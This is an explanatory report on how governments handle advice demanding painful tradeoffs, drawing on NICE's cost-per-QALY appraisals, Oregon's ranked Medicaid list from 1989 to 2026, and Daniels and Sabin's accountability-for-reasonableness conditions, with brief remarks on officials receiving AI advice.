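# How governments can handle AI advice that demands painful tradeoffs

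## Painful tradeoffs, rationing bodies and AI advice

A painful tradeoff is a choice that accepts foreseeable harm to some people to secure a larger benefit for others. Governments face such choices whenever they divide a limited supply of money, staff or organs, and AI systems increasingly advise the officials who make them. Health care has a long public record of these choices. In 2010 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund, considered trastuzumab for people whose stomach cancer had spread. Refusing it would have been a painful tradeoff, because these patients would have lost a drug that helped them while the NHS kept money that could do more good for others. NICE recommended the drug. Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs*, estimate that for every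 year of healthy life the drug brought to people with stomach cancer, other NHS patients lost 2.88 years.

So approval did harm too. It harmed people scattered across the health service who had no way of knowing about it, whereas a refusal would have harmed people with a diagnosis and a doctor to argue for them. The same difference would arise if an AI system advised on the choice, even if it got the arithmetic right.

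### What a recommendation contains

A recommendation proposes a course of action, while a decision commits the money and makes somebody answerable for it. NICE formally only recommends, but the NHS has a legal duty to fund the treatments that NICE backs in its technology appraisals (its assessments of individual treatments), as *Six ways in which NHS financial pressures can affect patient care*, from the health think tank The King's Fund, explains. For those treatments, the advice is very nearly the decision. An AI adviser is an AI system that makes recommendations to officials who keep the power to decide, though how much power they have in practice depends on whether they ever use it.

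A recommendation also mixes forecasts with value judgements. The advice "do not fund this drug" rests on forecasts of how much longer patients will live with the drug, what it will cost, and what hospitals would otherwise do with the money. Officials can test these forecasts against trials and accounts. But the advice also rests on judgements that no trial of the drug will settle, such as how much worse a year in constant pain is than a year in good health, or whether a year should count for more when the patient is close to death. Officials who check only the forecasts leave these judgements to whoever designed the calculation, or to the AI system.

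### Why every health system rations

*A survey of Ethiopian physicians’ experiences of bedside rationing* defines rationing as withholding services that could benefit patients because resources, including beds, staff, time and money, are scarce. Any health system with a fixed budget ends up rationing, even outside emergencies. According to The King’s Fund, when demand exceeds the budget, a hospital or other provider can run a deficit for a short time, become more productive, restrict access or let quality fall. Once it runs out of productivity gains, it can only restrict access or let quality fall.

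Much of this rationing is implicit, and nobody announces a choice between patients. Queues are the obvious example. Kirby (2026), in *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target*, reported in October 2026 that only about 65% of waits for treatment in England were under 18 weeks. The target is 92%, and the NHS has missed it for around a decade. Doctors also ration at the bedside, which *Hidden bedside rationing in the Netherlands* defines as withholding something that would help the patient because of what it would cost someone else. The patient may never find out. Managers ration too. In The King’s Fund's *Tight budgets and tough choices*, which draws on six anonymous interviews with NHS executives in spring 2025, one executive described an instruction to hold off treating anyone outside the most urgent category.

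Rationing is explicit when a public body, known as a rationing body, openly decides or advises on which treatments the health system will and will not fund. NICE is the best-known example. *Priority-setting for achieving universal health coverage* argues that explicit choices make it easier to identify the people responsible and hold them to account, though scholars dispute whether that openness is worth the conflict it brings.

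No country has a purely explicit system of rationing. The NHS has no list of guaranteed services, and local managers and clinicians still make many of the choices. When NICE approves an expensive drug, it does so in public and publishes its reasons. The money then has to come out of the rest of the budget, where rationing is mostly implicit, so the approval leads to unannounced refusals elsewhere.

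### Counting what a choice costs

A rationing body needs a common unit to compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement. The usual one is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life weighted by its quality. Full health has a weight of 1 and a state that people judge as bad as death has a weight of 0, with some states rated below 0. Four extra years at a weight of 0.5 make 2 QALYs, as does raising someone's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years. The weights come from the public and, in a sense, measure people's values. *Changes to NICE's cost-effectiveness thresholds confirmed* (NICE, 2025) describes asking thousands of people how good or bad different states of health would be.

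The cost per QALY is the extra cost of a treatment over current care, divided by the extra QALYs it brings. The threshold is the cost per QALY above which a rationing body will normally refuse a treatment. For most medicines in England, the threshold is now a range of £25,000 to £35,000.

Opportunity cost is the benefit lost elsewhere because a health system used its money, staff or organs here. People often confuse it with the threshold, which is a rule that somebody chose. Opportunity cost depends on what the rest of the health service actually achieves with its money, and economists can try to estimate it. Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) did so in a study of how to estimate a threshold for NICE. They compared differences in spending between local health areas with differences in deaths from the diseases concerned, then converted the result into QALYs. Their central estimate was one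 QALY gained for every £12,936 the NHS spent at the margin, with a 0.89 probability that the true figure was below £20,000. The UK health department uses £15,000 per QALY in its own assessments.

For example, a hypothetical drug that adds £30,000 to the cost of treating each patient and gives each one 0.5 QALY costs £30,000 ÷ 0.5 = £60,000 per QALY. Treating 1,000 patients costs an extra £30 million and gains 500 QALYs. At £15,000 per QALY, the same money would have gained 2,000 QALYs elsewhere in the health service. The table also includes two lower prices for the drug.

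| Extra cost per patient | Cost per QALY | Total for 1,000 patients | QALYs gained | QALYs lost elsewhere | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £60,000 | £30 million | 500 | 2,000 | −1,500 |
| £17,500 | £35,000 | £17.5 million | 500 | about 1,167 | about −667 |
| £7,500 | £15,000 | £7.5 million | 500 | 500 | 0 |

*An illustration with invented figures for the drug, valuing QALYs elsewhere at £15,000 each.*

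In the middle row, the drug costs £35,000 per QALY, which is at the top of the English range. A committee could well approve it, even though the population would lose more health than it gained.

Naci and colleagues found this pattern in NICE's past decisions. They estimated that 183 new drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 brought patients 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75.1 billion. The same money could have produced 5.00 million QALYs if spent on existing services. This net loss of 1.25 million depends mostly on the estimate that existing services produce a QALY for every £15,000 spent. The new drugs cost almost exactly £20,000 per QALY on average, so the loss would become a gain if existing services needed more than that to produce one. Claxton and colleagues thought this unlikely, though their data on spending date from 2008. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade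 body, points out in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* that companies have agreed to pay back NHS spending on branded medicines above a set rate of growth. Naci and colleagues left out such rebates because they were too low in those years to change the result much. It seems fairly safe to conclude that there was a net loss, though its size is uncertain.

Someone could accept all these figures and still want to fund the drug. NICE's *Our principles* states that evidence of costs and benefits alone should not settle a recommendation, and for years NICE applied a higher limit of £50,000 per QALY to drugs that extended life for people close to death. According to *NICE's new methods*, drugs approved on those terms between 2009 and 2011 gave dying patients an estimated 12,401 QALYs a year, while other patients lost between 18,330 and 27,496. The policy would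 break even only if a QALY for a dying patient were worth between 1.5 and 2.2 times a QALY for anyone else, and whether it is worth that much is a value judgement that the arithmetic cannot settle.

### Identified and unidentified victims

If a rationing body refuses the invented drug, the loss falls on 1,000 identifiable people, who know which drug they did not get and who refused it. If it approves the drug, the larger loss falls on people whom nobody can list, though one can guess at who they are. *NICE’s Cost-Effectiveness Range* notes that hip and knee replacements and hernia repairs cost the NHS less than £10,000 per QALY and are often cut first when money is short. The executives who spoke to The King’s Fund mentioned cuts to community services for children and to psychiatric support for people with cancer. But a man who waits an extra eight months for a new hip has no reason to connect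 the delay with a drug approval, and nobody could prove the connection in his case.

People give more readily to save one identified person than to prevent deaths among people they can't identify. *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 description of this pattern. He wrote that people will swamp the post office with coins for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation to live until Christmas, but few will donate when told that hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax and preventable deaths will rise slightly. Jenni and Loewenstein give the example of Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who spent 58 hours trapped in a well in 1987 and whose family received more than $700,000 in donations. They argue that similar sums spent on preventive care for children could save hundreds of lives.

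They tested four explanations: that identified victims are more vivid, that their deaths are certain unless someone acts, that the decision comes after the accident instead of before it, and that a rescue saves a large share of the group at risk. Only the last emerged as an important cause. The girl in the well is the entire group at risk. Similarly, the patients refused a drug are everyone who needs it, while those who lose by its approval are a small fraction of the whole population.

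The laboratory evidence for the effect is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records that Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated a well-known donation experiment from 2007 and found no sign of the effect. This may not matter much for rationing. A refused patient can appeal, go to court or give an interview, but a displaced patient can do none of these, because nobody, including that patient, knows who was displaced. That imbalance would remain even if everyone felt equal sympathy for both.

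The ethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" in 1986 for the strong inclination to save an identifiable person in danger, whatever the consequences for unidentified others. According to *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*, Jonsen thought the imperative was morally significant and that it tended to grow into a compulsion. People disagree about whether governments should give in to it. Some philosophers hold that leaving a known person to die is wrong in a way that slightly raising risk across a population is not. *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* discusses the objection that favouring known people rewards whoever is "lucky enough or manipulative enough to attract media attention". *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* reports another objection, that a funding policy covers future patients, and nobody can identify in advance who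 will gain or lose from it. That is true of future patients, but the campaigners will usually be people who already have the disease.

NICE holds that it cannot apply the rule of rescue and that its calculations must include people "who are not known and not represented". Karl Claxton, in the University of York's *Introducing ‘more patient reality’ into NHS spending decisions*, hoped that measuring opportunity cost would make such people "less abstract".

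### Two ways to mishandle the advice

Suppose an AI adviser recommends refusing the invented drug at £30,000 per patient. Officials can go wrong by adopting the advice without examining its evidence, values or alternatives. The gain of 0.5 QALY might be an extrapolation from a short trial; Naci and colleagues note that most cancer drugs have no evidence of longer survival when NICE assesses them. The weights might undervalue something patients care about. Or the manufacturer might have accepted £7,500, which would have removed the tradeoff, and 1,000 people would have gone without the drug unnecessarily.

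Officials can also ignore the advice. They fund the drug because refusing would bring bad news coverage, and nobody says what was wrong with the calculation. On the figures above, other patients lose 2,000 QALYs so that those who receive the drug can gain 500. In a reasoned override, by contrast, elected politicians or officials explain which forecast they doubt or which value they weigh differently. They may be mistaken, but other people can challenge their reasons.

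Rationing bodies are a useful comparison because they have faced both dangers for more than thirty years. They receive advice, partly in the form of a calculation, that some identifiable people should go without treatment, and they have had to defend their decisions to patients, judges and ministers. Much of that record is public, including the failures. But health care has the QALY as an imperfect common unit, while a government choosing which flood defenses to abandon or which schools to close may have none. Most rationing bodies also work within a set budget, which forces them to decide who loses, whereas other departments can borrow or postpone. Finally, an outsider can check a published formula line by line, which is much harder to do with an AI adviser's reasoning.

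## Oregon's ranked list of treatments, 1989 to 2026

In May 1990 Oregon published a computed ranking of about 2,000 medical procedures to help legislators decide what the state should pay for. The commission that produced the ranking found it indefensible and soon replaced it. Outsiders could check the calculation line by line, and several did, so people can still argue about what went wrong.

### A refused transplant and a bargain

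States run Medicaid, the public insurance program for Americans on low incomes, and share its cost with the federal government. In 1987 Oregon's legislators cut Medicaid spending on bone marrow transplants for a handful of patients in favor of prenatal care for more than 1,200 women, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oregon’s New Medical Plan Seeks to Ration Treatment*. John Kitzhaber, an emergency-room doctor who was then president of the state Senate, recalls in Willamette Week's *John Kitzhaber Is Still Fighting for His Oregon Health Plan* (2026) that the cut was "pretty much unreported and uncontroversial".

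Then Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukemia, needed one of those transplants. His family tried to raise $100,000 while the national news followed the case, but he died in December 1987. Some legislators moved to restore funding for about eight patients with pending applications. Kitzhaber opposed them. He agreed that transplants had merit, but he asked where the next dollar of health spending would do the most good and argued that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care.

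That argument led to a 1989 law creating the Health Services Commission, whose eleven members were five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker and four representatives of consumers and purchasers. The commission had to rank health services from most to least important for the whole population covered. Legislators would then draw a line across the list where the budget ran out. DiPrete and Coffman explain in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that legislators could move the line but not change the order, so they could not fund a favored treatment without also funding everything ranked above it.

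Oregon planned to cover more people for fewer services. When money ran short, the state would drop services from the bottom of the list instead of removing people from the program or paying doctors less than their costs. Medicaid had mostly covered mothers and children in deep poverty. The plan would extend it to everyone in poverty and require employers to offer their workers the same package.

The plan initially exempted elderly, blind and disabled recipients, so poor mothers and their children would give up services to pay for the people newly covered. Congressman Henry Waxman objected to this. State senators also voted against applying the same cutoff to their own health insurance. Ellen Pinney, who led a coalition of 96 labor, senior and other groups, saw the vote as a broken promise and asked why a package supposedly adequate for all Oregonians was not adequate for legislators.

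### How the first formula worked

The commission ranked pairs of conditions and treatments, such as appendicitis and appendectomy. It needed three numbers for each pair: what the treatment cost, how much it improved a patient's life, and how long the improvement lasted.

Outcome studies were scarce, so hundreds of specialists estimated what would probably happen to patients with and without treatment. The commission scored those outcomes on a scale adapted from California, which starts at 1 for good health and subtracts a weight for each symptom and limitation. The Office of Technology Assessment, then the research agency of the US Congress, gives an example in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (1992). A patient has a cough (0.257), spends most of the day in bed (0.077), and can manage self-care but no work or other main activity (0.061). The patient's score is 1 − 0.257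 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605. Oregon got its own weights from a telephone survey of 1,001 residents.

The net benefit of a treatment was the average score patients could expect with it, minus the average score without it. If a treatment gave the patient above a 50% chance of full health, and no chance of improvement without it, the net benefit would be half of 0.395, or about 0.2. The commission then calculated:

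**rating = cost ÷ (net benefit × years the benefit lasts)**

This is close to a cost per QALY, and a lower rating meant a higher place on the list. Two pairs of adjacent treatments became notorious. David Hadorn, a physician and health policy researcher, discussed them in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991). The commission's figures were as follows:

| Rank | Treatment | Cost | Net benefit | Years | Rating |
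|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 | Capping the exposed pulp of a tooth | $38.10 | 0.08 | 4 | 117.6 |
| 372 | Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | 117.8 |
| 376 | Splints for a jaw-joint disorder | $98.51 | 0.16 | 5 | 122.2 |
| 377 | Appendectomy for appendicitis | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 122.5 |

*The net benefits are rounded, so recalculating gives slightly different ratings.*

An appendectomy gives a patient about 46.6 years of healthy life (0.97 × 48), while capping a tooth gives 0.32 (0.08 × 4). But one appendectomy costs as much as about 151 capped teeth, which on these figures add up to about 48 years of healthy life, slightly more than the appendectomy gives.

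The commissioners would not accept this. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan as state staff, write that the list conflicted substantially with the judgement of every member, physician or not. In another example they give, treatment for crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions.

### Bad data or the rule of rescue

David Eddy, a physician and mathematician, defended the method in *Oregon's Methods: Did Cost-effectiveness Analysis Fail?* (1991). He thought the commission had carried it out badly, using poor estimates of cost and benefit and categories too broad to mean much. He also thought people who found the ranking absurd were comparing one appendectomy with one tooth treatment, when they should have compared it with all the teeth the same money could treat.

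The first part of this argument has a lot of merit. If the net benefit of capping a tooth had been 0.07 instead of 0.08, its rating would have been about 136 and the appendectomy would have ranked above it. No telephone survey can measure quality of life that finely. The callers dialed about 4,500 numbers to get 1,001 interviews, and asked people to rate most symptoms one at a time, imagining each as permanent. The categories were crude too. On the Californian scale, toothache, a runny nose and any trouble hearing shared a single weight, as did a lisp and a complete inability to speak.

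The way people were asked probably mattered even more. They rated each health state from 0 to 100 without having to give anything up, which seems to have exaggerated minor problems. The Californian scale subtracts 0.101 for wearing glasses or contact lenses, which implies that ten years of wearing glasses is as bad as losing a year of healthy life. Oregon's figures valued capping a tooth at 0.32 of a healthy year, or nearly four months, but few people would give up that much life to have a tooth capped. The Office of Technology Assessment describes a method, the time trade-off, in which a trained interviewer asks people how much life they would give up for better health, but the interviews are long.

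Hadorn thought the list would have failed even with better numbers. He argued that cost-effectiveness analysis conflicts with the rule of rescue. People will not let someone die of appendicitis so that the money can pay for capping many other people's teeth, and a plan that depends on their doing so will fail.

If the survey had exaggerated the value of a capped tooth a hundredfold, correcting the error would rank the appendectomy far above tooth capping and remove the notorious example. But capping about 15,000 teeth would still outweigh saving a life. Eddy's position requires accepting that some number of capped teeth outweighs a life. Someone who rejects this however large the number objects to adding up small benefits at all, and no survey can resolve that objection.

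Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether people add benefits up in this way in *Individual Utilities Are Inconsistent with Rationing Choices* (1996). They asked people to rate health conditions and to choose between treating different numbers of patients with those conditions. When choosing between patients, people gave the severely ill far more priority than their ratings implied. So even a list based on accurate ratings would have displeased the people who gave them.

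This supports Hadorn, though not quite on the rule of rescue as he described it, because nobody knew in 1990 who would get appendicitis. The commissioners may have thought that a large benefit to one person matters more than the same total benefit spread thinly over many. That principle is defensible, and it doesn't depend on knowing who the person is. The rule of rescue applies later, when somebody has to refuse a known patient like Coby Howard. Bad measurement seems to explain the absurdities of the first list, but Hadorn is probably right that a well-measured list would also have run into trouble.

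If an AI adviser recommended something that looked absurd, officials would likewise have to ask whether the numbers or the values were wrong. People could investigate this in Oregon because they had separate figures for cost, benefit and duration. A ranking alone, even with a persuasive explanation, would not have been enough.

### Ranked categories and corrections by hand

The commission dropped the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories, which it ranked by importance before considering cost. Treatments that prevent death from an acute condition and lead to full recovery came first. Maternity care was second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery were third. Preventive care for children was fourth, comfort care seventh and infertility treatment fifteenth. Treatments that bring little or no improvement in quality of life came last. Within each category, the commission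 ordered treatments by effectiveness and cost.

The commission drew on public input to order the categories. Besides the telephone survey, there were twelve public hearings and about 50 community meetings, where facilitators helped people identify values they broadly shared. Ian Timm, whose group Oregon Health Decisions ran the meetings, told the Los Angeles Times that Oregonians turned out to value quality of life more than length of life.

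The meetings probably could not show what Oregonians valued. Romana Hasnain and Michael Garland's report on them, *Health Care in Common* (1990), recorded about 1,000 participants. Roughly seven in ten worked in health care, and only about one in twenty were on Medicaid, the program whose coverage the list would limit. Participants also discussed values in general terms, without having to choose between treatments, so the meetings were closer to consultation than to deliberation.

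Finally, the commissioners moved individual treatments up or down "by hand" where the result still looked wrong to them. Perry and Hotze (2011), in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*, describe this as the step that resolved most of the problems. Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) reports that over 70% of lines needed hand adjustment under the older method. If commissioners have to correct that many, the stated method explains rather little of the final order, and someone who wants to know why a treatment ranks where it does has to ask the commissioners.

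There is still a reasonable case for correcting the list by hand, because the commissioners knew things about medicine that the categories left out and, unlike a formula, they were publicly accountable for the list. But an outsider looking at the finished list can't tell whether a correction removed an error or introduced a prejudice unless the reason for each move was recorded.

In 2006 the commission rebuilt the method, and the new list took effect in 2008. It gave nine categories weights from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for inconsequential care. The commissioners then scored each treatment on several scales and multiplied:

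**score = category weight × (sum of impact scores) × effectiveness × need for service**

The impact scores cover healthy life, suffering, effects on other people, the vulnerability of those affected and, for some categories, prevention of complications. Schizophrenia falls under chronic disease management, which has a weight of 75, so it scores 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600. A mild sprain scores 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2. Oregon uses cost only to break ties between scores.

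Under this method, the commission adjusted fewer than 5% of lines by hand, which makes the list easier to check. But the commissioners chose the category weights themselves, so they now applied at the beginning much of the judgement they had previously applied at the end. The weights raise schizophrenia's score from 120 times the sprain's to 1,800 times.

The new weights also complicate Hadorn's argument that people cannot tolerate lifesaving treatment ranking below less important services. Treatments aimed at curing or controlling fatal conditions, including appendectomies and cancer treatment, fell to the sixth category with a weight of 40, behind contraception at 70 and comfort care at 65. If Hadorn was right, this should have caused an outcry, but DiPrete and Coffman mention none. They expected the set of unfunded services to stay virtually the same, and people seem to mind the order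 of a list much less when everything they care about is still funded.

### The disability objection

In 1991 legislators voted to fund 587 of the 709 treatments then on the list. Oregon needed the federal government to waive some Medicaid rules, and in August 1992 the federal health department refused. Its lawyers thought the method conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act, a 1990 law against discrimination, because the survey might have brought public prejudice about life with a disability into the ranking.

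The scoring can disadvantage disabled people even if nobody is hostile to them. On the Californian scale, someone with paralyzed legs who moves their own wheelchair loses 0.333 for the paralysis and 0.060 for the limited movement, leaving 0.607. Ten more years of life for that person count as 6.07 years, while ten years for someone in good health count as 10. A treatment that saves lives but leaves people paralyzed would therefore rank below an equally expensive one that restores them fully. The survey also asked members of the general public to imagine these states, and most of them had presumably never used a wheelchair.

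Oregon could reply that it ranked treatments, not patients. A wheelchair user with appendicitis would get the same appendectomy as anyone else. That answers part of the objection, but it doesn't address conditions that cause disability or treatments that only disabled people need. The 17 categories raised the same problem, because they ranked saving a life with full recovery two places above saving a life without full recovery.

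The commissioners denied any bias but agreed to remove the survey results. Federal officials would allow only two objective factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. They approved a revised plan in 1993, and it began the following year. The Office of Technology Assessment had already found that net benefit, the measure that used the survey, had little effect on the order of the list. DiPrete and Coffman report that once the survey results were gone, the commissioners' subjective judgement became more important and brought many of the public's values back into the list. Any bias in those values would have returned as well, with no published weights to reveal it.

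### How much the list rationed

Oregon's list excluded less care than its reputation suggests. The state always paid for diagnosis, whatever the patient turned out to have. In 1991, most of the conditions below the line, where the state stopped paying for treatment, would either get better without treatment or not get better with it. Officials gave the common cold and uncomplicated hemorrhoids as examples of the first kind. The second kind included terminal cancer, for which the state would pay for comfort care but not for attempts at a cure. Some exclusions were more serious, such as surgery for a slipped disk, the first treatment below the line.

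By 2007, the state's actuary estimated that the funded part of the list cost about 90% as much as the whole list would have. Much of the expensive care ranked high, so cutting from the bottom saved little. Cutting further would have been hard to defend, because some of the lowest-ranked funded treatments were for serious, treatable conditions.

Coverage, the other half of the bargain, did better for a while. Of the five to six million people who lived in Oregon at some point between the list's introduction and 2007, about 1.5 million had coverage under it at some time. The list was not the only reason, and Perry and Hotze note that some observers credit a cigarette tax and managed care for the plan's success. The requirement on employers never took effect, so the list governed only public insurance.

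When revenue fell, the federal government was reluctant to let Oregon cut services, so the state cut eligibility and payments instead, which the list was supposed to prevent. In 2003 the state split the plan in two and charged higher premiums to people who had gained coverage through the expansion. Enrollment in that group fell from 104,000 in 2002 to 49,000, and people who left lost all their coverage under the plan, not just the lowest-ranked treatments.

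In 2012 the federal government went further and barred Oregon from moving the cutoff up the list if that would reduce benefits. The cutoff was meant to adjust spending to the budget, but for fourteen years the state has been unable to use it to save money. That year, legislators funded 498 of 692 lines, and the terms fixed the cutoff between chronic sinusitis and keratoconjunctivitis, an eye inflammation. In 2026, after years of merging and rewriting lines, the state funds 470 of 641, and keratoconjunctivitis is still the first unfunded line, at number 471.

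### The end of refusal by rank

By 1 January 2027, the federal terms approved in 2022 require Oregon to stop using the list to decide what it covers. After that, the state must describe its benefits in the same broad categories as other states and cover medically necessary treatment within them, subject to limits set out in its formal Medicaid plan. Oregon has had to cover medically necessary treatment for people under 21 since 2023.

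Oregon's officials asked the federal agency how much of the list they could keep. *Prioritized List Conversation Follow-Ups* (Sandoe, 2025) includes the agency's answers from January 2026. The state may use the list to guide decisions about medical necessity, but it may not refuse a treatment for ranking below the line. The answers do not obviously forbid ranking itself, but the Oregon Health Authority, which runs Medicaid in the state, planned to drop the ranking too, as Hathi and Sandoe (2026) told legislators in February in *The Prioritized List of Health Services and the Benefit Update Project (BUP)*.

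The agency wanted state law to match. It had withdrawn a first bill in 2025 after stiff opposition from care organizations, the regional bodies that administer Medicaid benefits and have incentives to hold down costs, The Lund Report found. A second bill, HB 4003, would have removed the list from state law and had the commission write clinical coverage policies instead. It died in committee in February 2026 after Kitzhaber and the care organizations campaigned against it, according to Willamette Week's *Bill to Alter Oregon Health Plan “Is Dead,” Sponsor Says* (2026). The agency said it would make the federal changes administratively. Legislators did pass HB 4040, which updates how the commission engages the public, according to the Legislative Policy and Research Office's *2026 Legislative Summary Report* (2026).

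The best argument for ending refusal by rank is that the line denies some people care they need. Most treatments below it have weak evidence or little effect, but the state concedes that some are medically necessary by its own definition and that it refuses them for lack of money. Adults in Oregon will gain physical therapy for chronic pelvic pain, surgery for diabetic foot ulcers, and treatment for allergies, among other treatments that Medicaid already covers in other states. *Notice of Intent* (Wilson, 2026) says that nobody will lose a service they have now and that the additions will raise the state's payments to care organizations by about 0.7%. This is a small increase, which suggests that the line was saving little money by the end.

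Kitzhaber defends the list by arguing that every state rations care, by dropping people, cutting benefits or paying providers less, and that only Oregon does it through a public process based on evidence. He expects the change to give agency officials more power, further from public view, just as the state faces an estimated $8 billion loss of federal funds. The agency replies that the commission will keep reviewing evidence in public and publishing its criteria. COHO, a group representing care organizations, argued more narrowly in *There is No Need for HB 4003* that the state could comply through rules and manuals and that the bill might expand coverage without controls on spending.

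Positions on the list followed interests fairly closely. A state working group that reported around the turn of the year voted six to two, with three abstentions, to keep the list in the new plan if possible. Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project Workgroup Recommendations* (2025) shows that five of the six votes in favor came from care organizations and the sixth from a dental care organization. The two members who voted against represented disability rights and legal aid, and the commission's own member abstained. The care organizations may still be right, since a clear list helps anyone who has to explain a refusal. But patients' advocates evidently did not think an explicit list protected their clients better than an individual judgement of medical need.

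Kitzhaber is right that something will be lost. The state could openly refuse a treatment below the line because it had chosen to spend the money elsewhere, even if the treatment worked. After January, it will normally be able to refuse a covered service only if the service is not medically necessary. Whoever refuses a service to save money will be tempted to stretch that definition, and the patient will then be disputing a doctor's opinion instead of a budget decision. However, patients can appeal on the facts of their own case. *Sustainable Medicaid Funding Advisory Group Meeting Notes* (Griffith, 2026) records that someone at the state advisory group's May 2026 meeting expected medical necessity to become harder to control and to end up being decided by administrative law judges.

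By July 2026 Oregon was considering $421 million in Medicaid cuts, including fewer benefits and limits on treatments, according to KLCC's *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts* (2026). Federal rules still let the state limit benefits and decide which optional services to cover, but it will have to make those cuts without a funding line.

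## What makes a rationing decision legitimate

Oregon's commissioners never found a ranking that everyone thought was right, and no rationing body is likely to. Legitimacy is a more realistic aim. A decision is legitimate if the people who lose by it have reason to accept it as fairly made. A legitimate decision can still be wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares such a decision to a "not guilty" verdict, which people can accept after a fair trial even if they believe the defendant did it.

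The best-known account of how rationing could become legitimate is accountability for reasonableness, which the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin set out in the late 1990s. They reported in *Accountability for reasonableness* (2008) that public health systems in Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Sweden were explicitly applying it.

### Why agreed principles run out

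In *Hellish Decisions in Healthcare*, Gray (2016) expects that as demand outgrows their budgets, health services will face more choices such as whether to move money from cancer to mental health, or from services for old people to services for children. In another chapter of the same book, Daniels explains why reasonable people disagree about these choices.

Daniels describes three conflicts between cost-effectiveness analysis and what most people think is fair. Under the analysis, a scarce treatment goes to the patients who will do best with it, but most people want others who would benefit substantially to have some chance too. The analysis gives no priority to the worst off, while most people would give them some. It also lets small benefits to many people outweigh a large benefit to a few, the issue Eddy and Hadorn disagreed about in the case of Oregon's capped teeth. The analysis at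 least follows definite principles, whereas "some priority" and "some chance" are too vague to be principles because they leave a committee to decide how much to give.

According to *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000), several countries tried to settle rationing questions in advance by setting up national commissions to write principles, but the principles proved too general and unclear to use.

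People who disagree about an outcome can sometimes still agree on how to reach one. Daniels borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls. A criminal trial is a fallible way of meeting an independent standard, which is to convict all the guilty and nobody else. Roulette has no such standard, so whoever wins a fair spin is the rightful winner. Rationing is more like roulette, because people haven't agreed on a standard for the right answer. But Daniels sees two differences. Someone may yet find an argument that settles one of the three conflicts, and the result of a fair procedure is fair only until then. Some results, such as discrimination by race or sex, are also unjust whatever the procedure.

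All this assumes people will find it easier to agree on a procedure than on who should get the money. Daniels thinks they often will.

### The four conditions

*Health care priority setting* lists the four conditions that a fair procedure has to meet. In substance, they are:

1. Publicity: the public must have access to decisions that limit care and to the rationales for them.
2. Relevance: the rationales must rest on evidence, reasons and principles that fair-minded people can agree are relevant to meeting a population's varied needs with limited resources.
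3. Appeals and revision: people must have a way to challenge decisions and resolve disputes, and decision-makers must be able to revise decisions in light of further evidence or arguments.
4. Enforcement: voluntary or public regulation must ensure that the procedure meets the first three conditions.

The case for publicity is that nobody should have to accept a decision about their own welfare without knowing the reasons for it. *Fairness and legitimacy of decisions during delivery of malaria services*, a study from Zambia, quotes the blunter claim that justice "cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned". The publicity condition therefore applies to the reasons for a decision as well as the list of covered treatments. Oregon's 1990 ranking met this condition, since critics could use the commission's own figures to attack the ranking. NICE fails it when it recommends temporary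 funding for a promising drug under a confidential deal with the manufacturer. Charlton and DiStefano (2024), in *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy*, point out that the cost per QALY behind such a decision usually stays secret. The secrecy may get the NHS a bigger discount, but outsiders cannot check whether the deal was worth it.

Relevance depends on who counts as fair-minded. Daniels and Sabin, whom Gray quotes, mean people who "seek to cooperate with others on terms they can justify to each other". The idea is that a patient who loses out needs a reason that could persuade someone in their position, and the decision-makers' convenience is not such a reason. The condition doesn't require agreement on how much each reason should weigh, so a committee may still have to vote. Daniels's example is the first HIV drugs in poor countries. In World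 Health Organization discussions, some people wanted to start in city hospitals, which would reach more patients, while others wanted to include some rural clinics to avoid widening an existing inequality. A decision for either plan would have met the condition.

The £50,000 limit that NICE used for drugs at the end of life probably did not rest on a reason that all patients could accept. *NICE and Fair?* (Charlton, 2019) reports that several people familiar with NICE thought the figure came from the political need to approve one cancer drug, which cost about that much per quality-adjusted life year. If they were right, a patient with some other disease had no reason to accept the limit.

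Appeals let the people affected by a decision point out what the committee missed, and revision lets the committee act on it. NICE's refusal of the Alzheimer's drugs lecanemab and donanemab met this condition at least in form, since its opponents could appeal. In 2000, Daniels discussed committees that chose new cancer and heart treatments. They had revised their own decisions and become more sensitive to differences between patients, but he thought they still needed a way for the people affected to appeal.

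Without enforcement, nothing ensures that the other three conditions are met. The US health department provided some enforcement by refusing Oregon's plan until the state removed the survey results from the ranking. Nobody did the same for NICE's £50,000 limit. Charlton and DiStefano explain that appellants cannot challenge a NICE policy for being unfair or inconsistent, that judges have been unwilling to question the substance of its decisions, and that Parliament has expressed concern without requiring changes.

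### How much a fair procedure can settle

The most common complaint about the four conditions is that the relevance condition excludes too little. Fair-minded people can agree that severity, cost, age, rarity and innovation all have some bearing on a decision. If the condition leaves their weights open, a committee can mention all of them and still make the decision it had already planned to make. *The ethical canary* reports that critics find the condition indeterminate and hard to apply, though others object that it excludes too much, including reasons based on faith.

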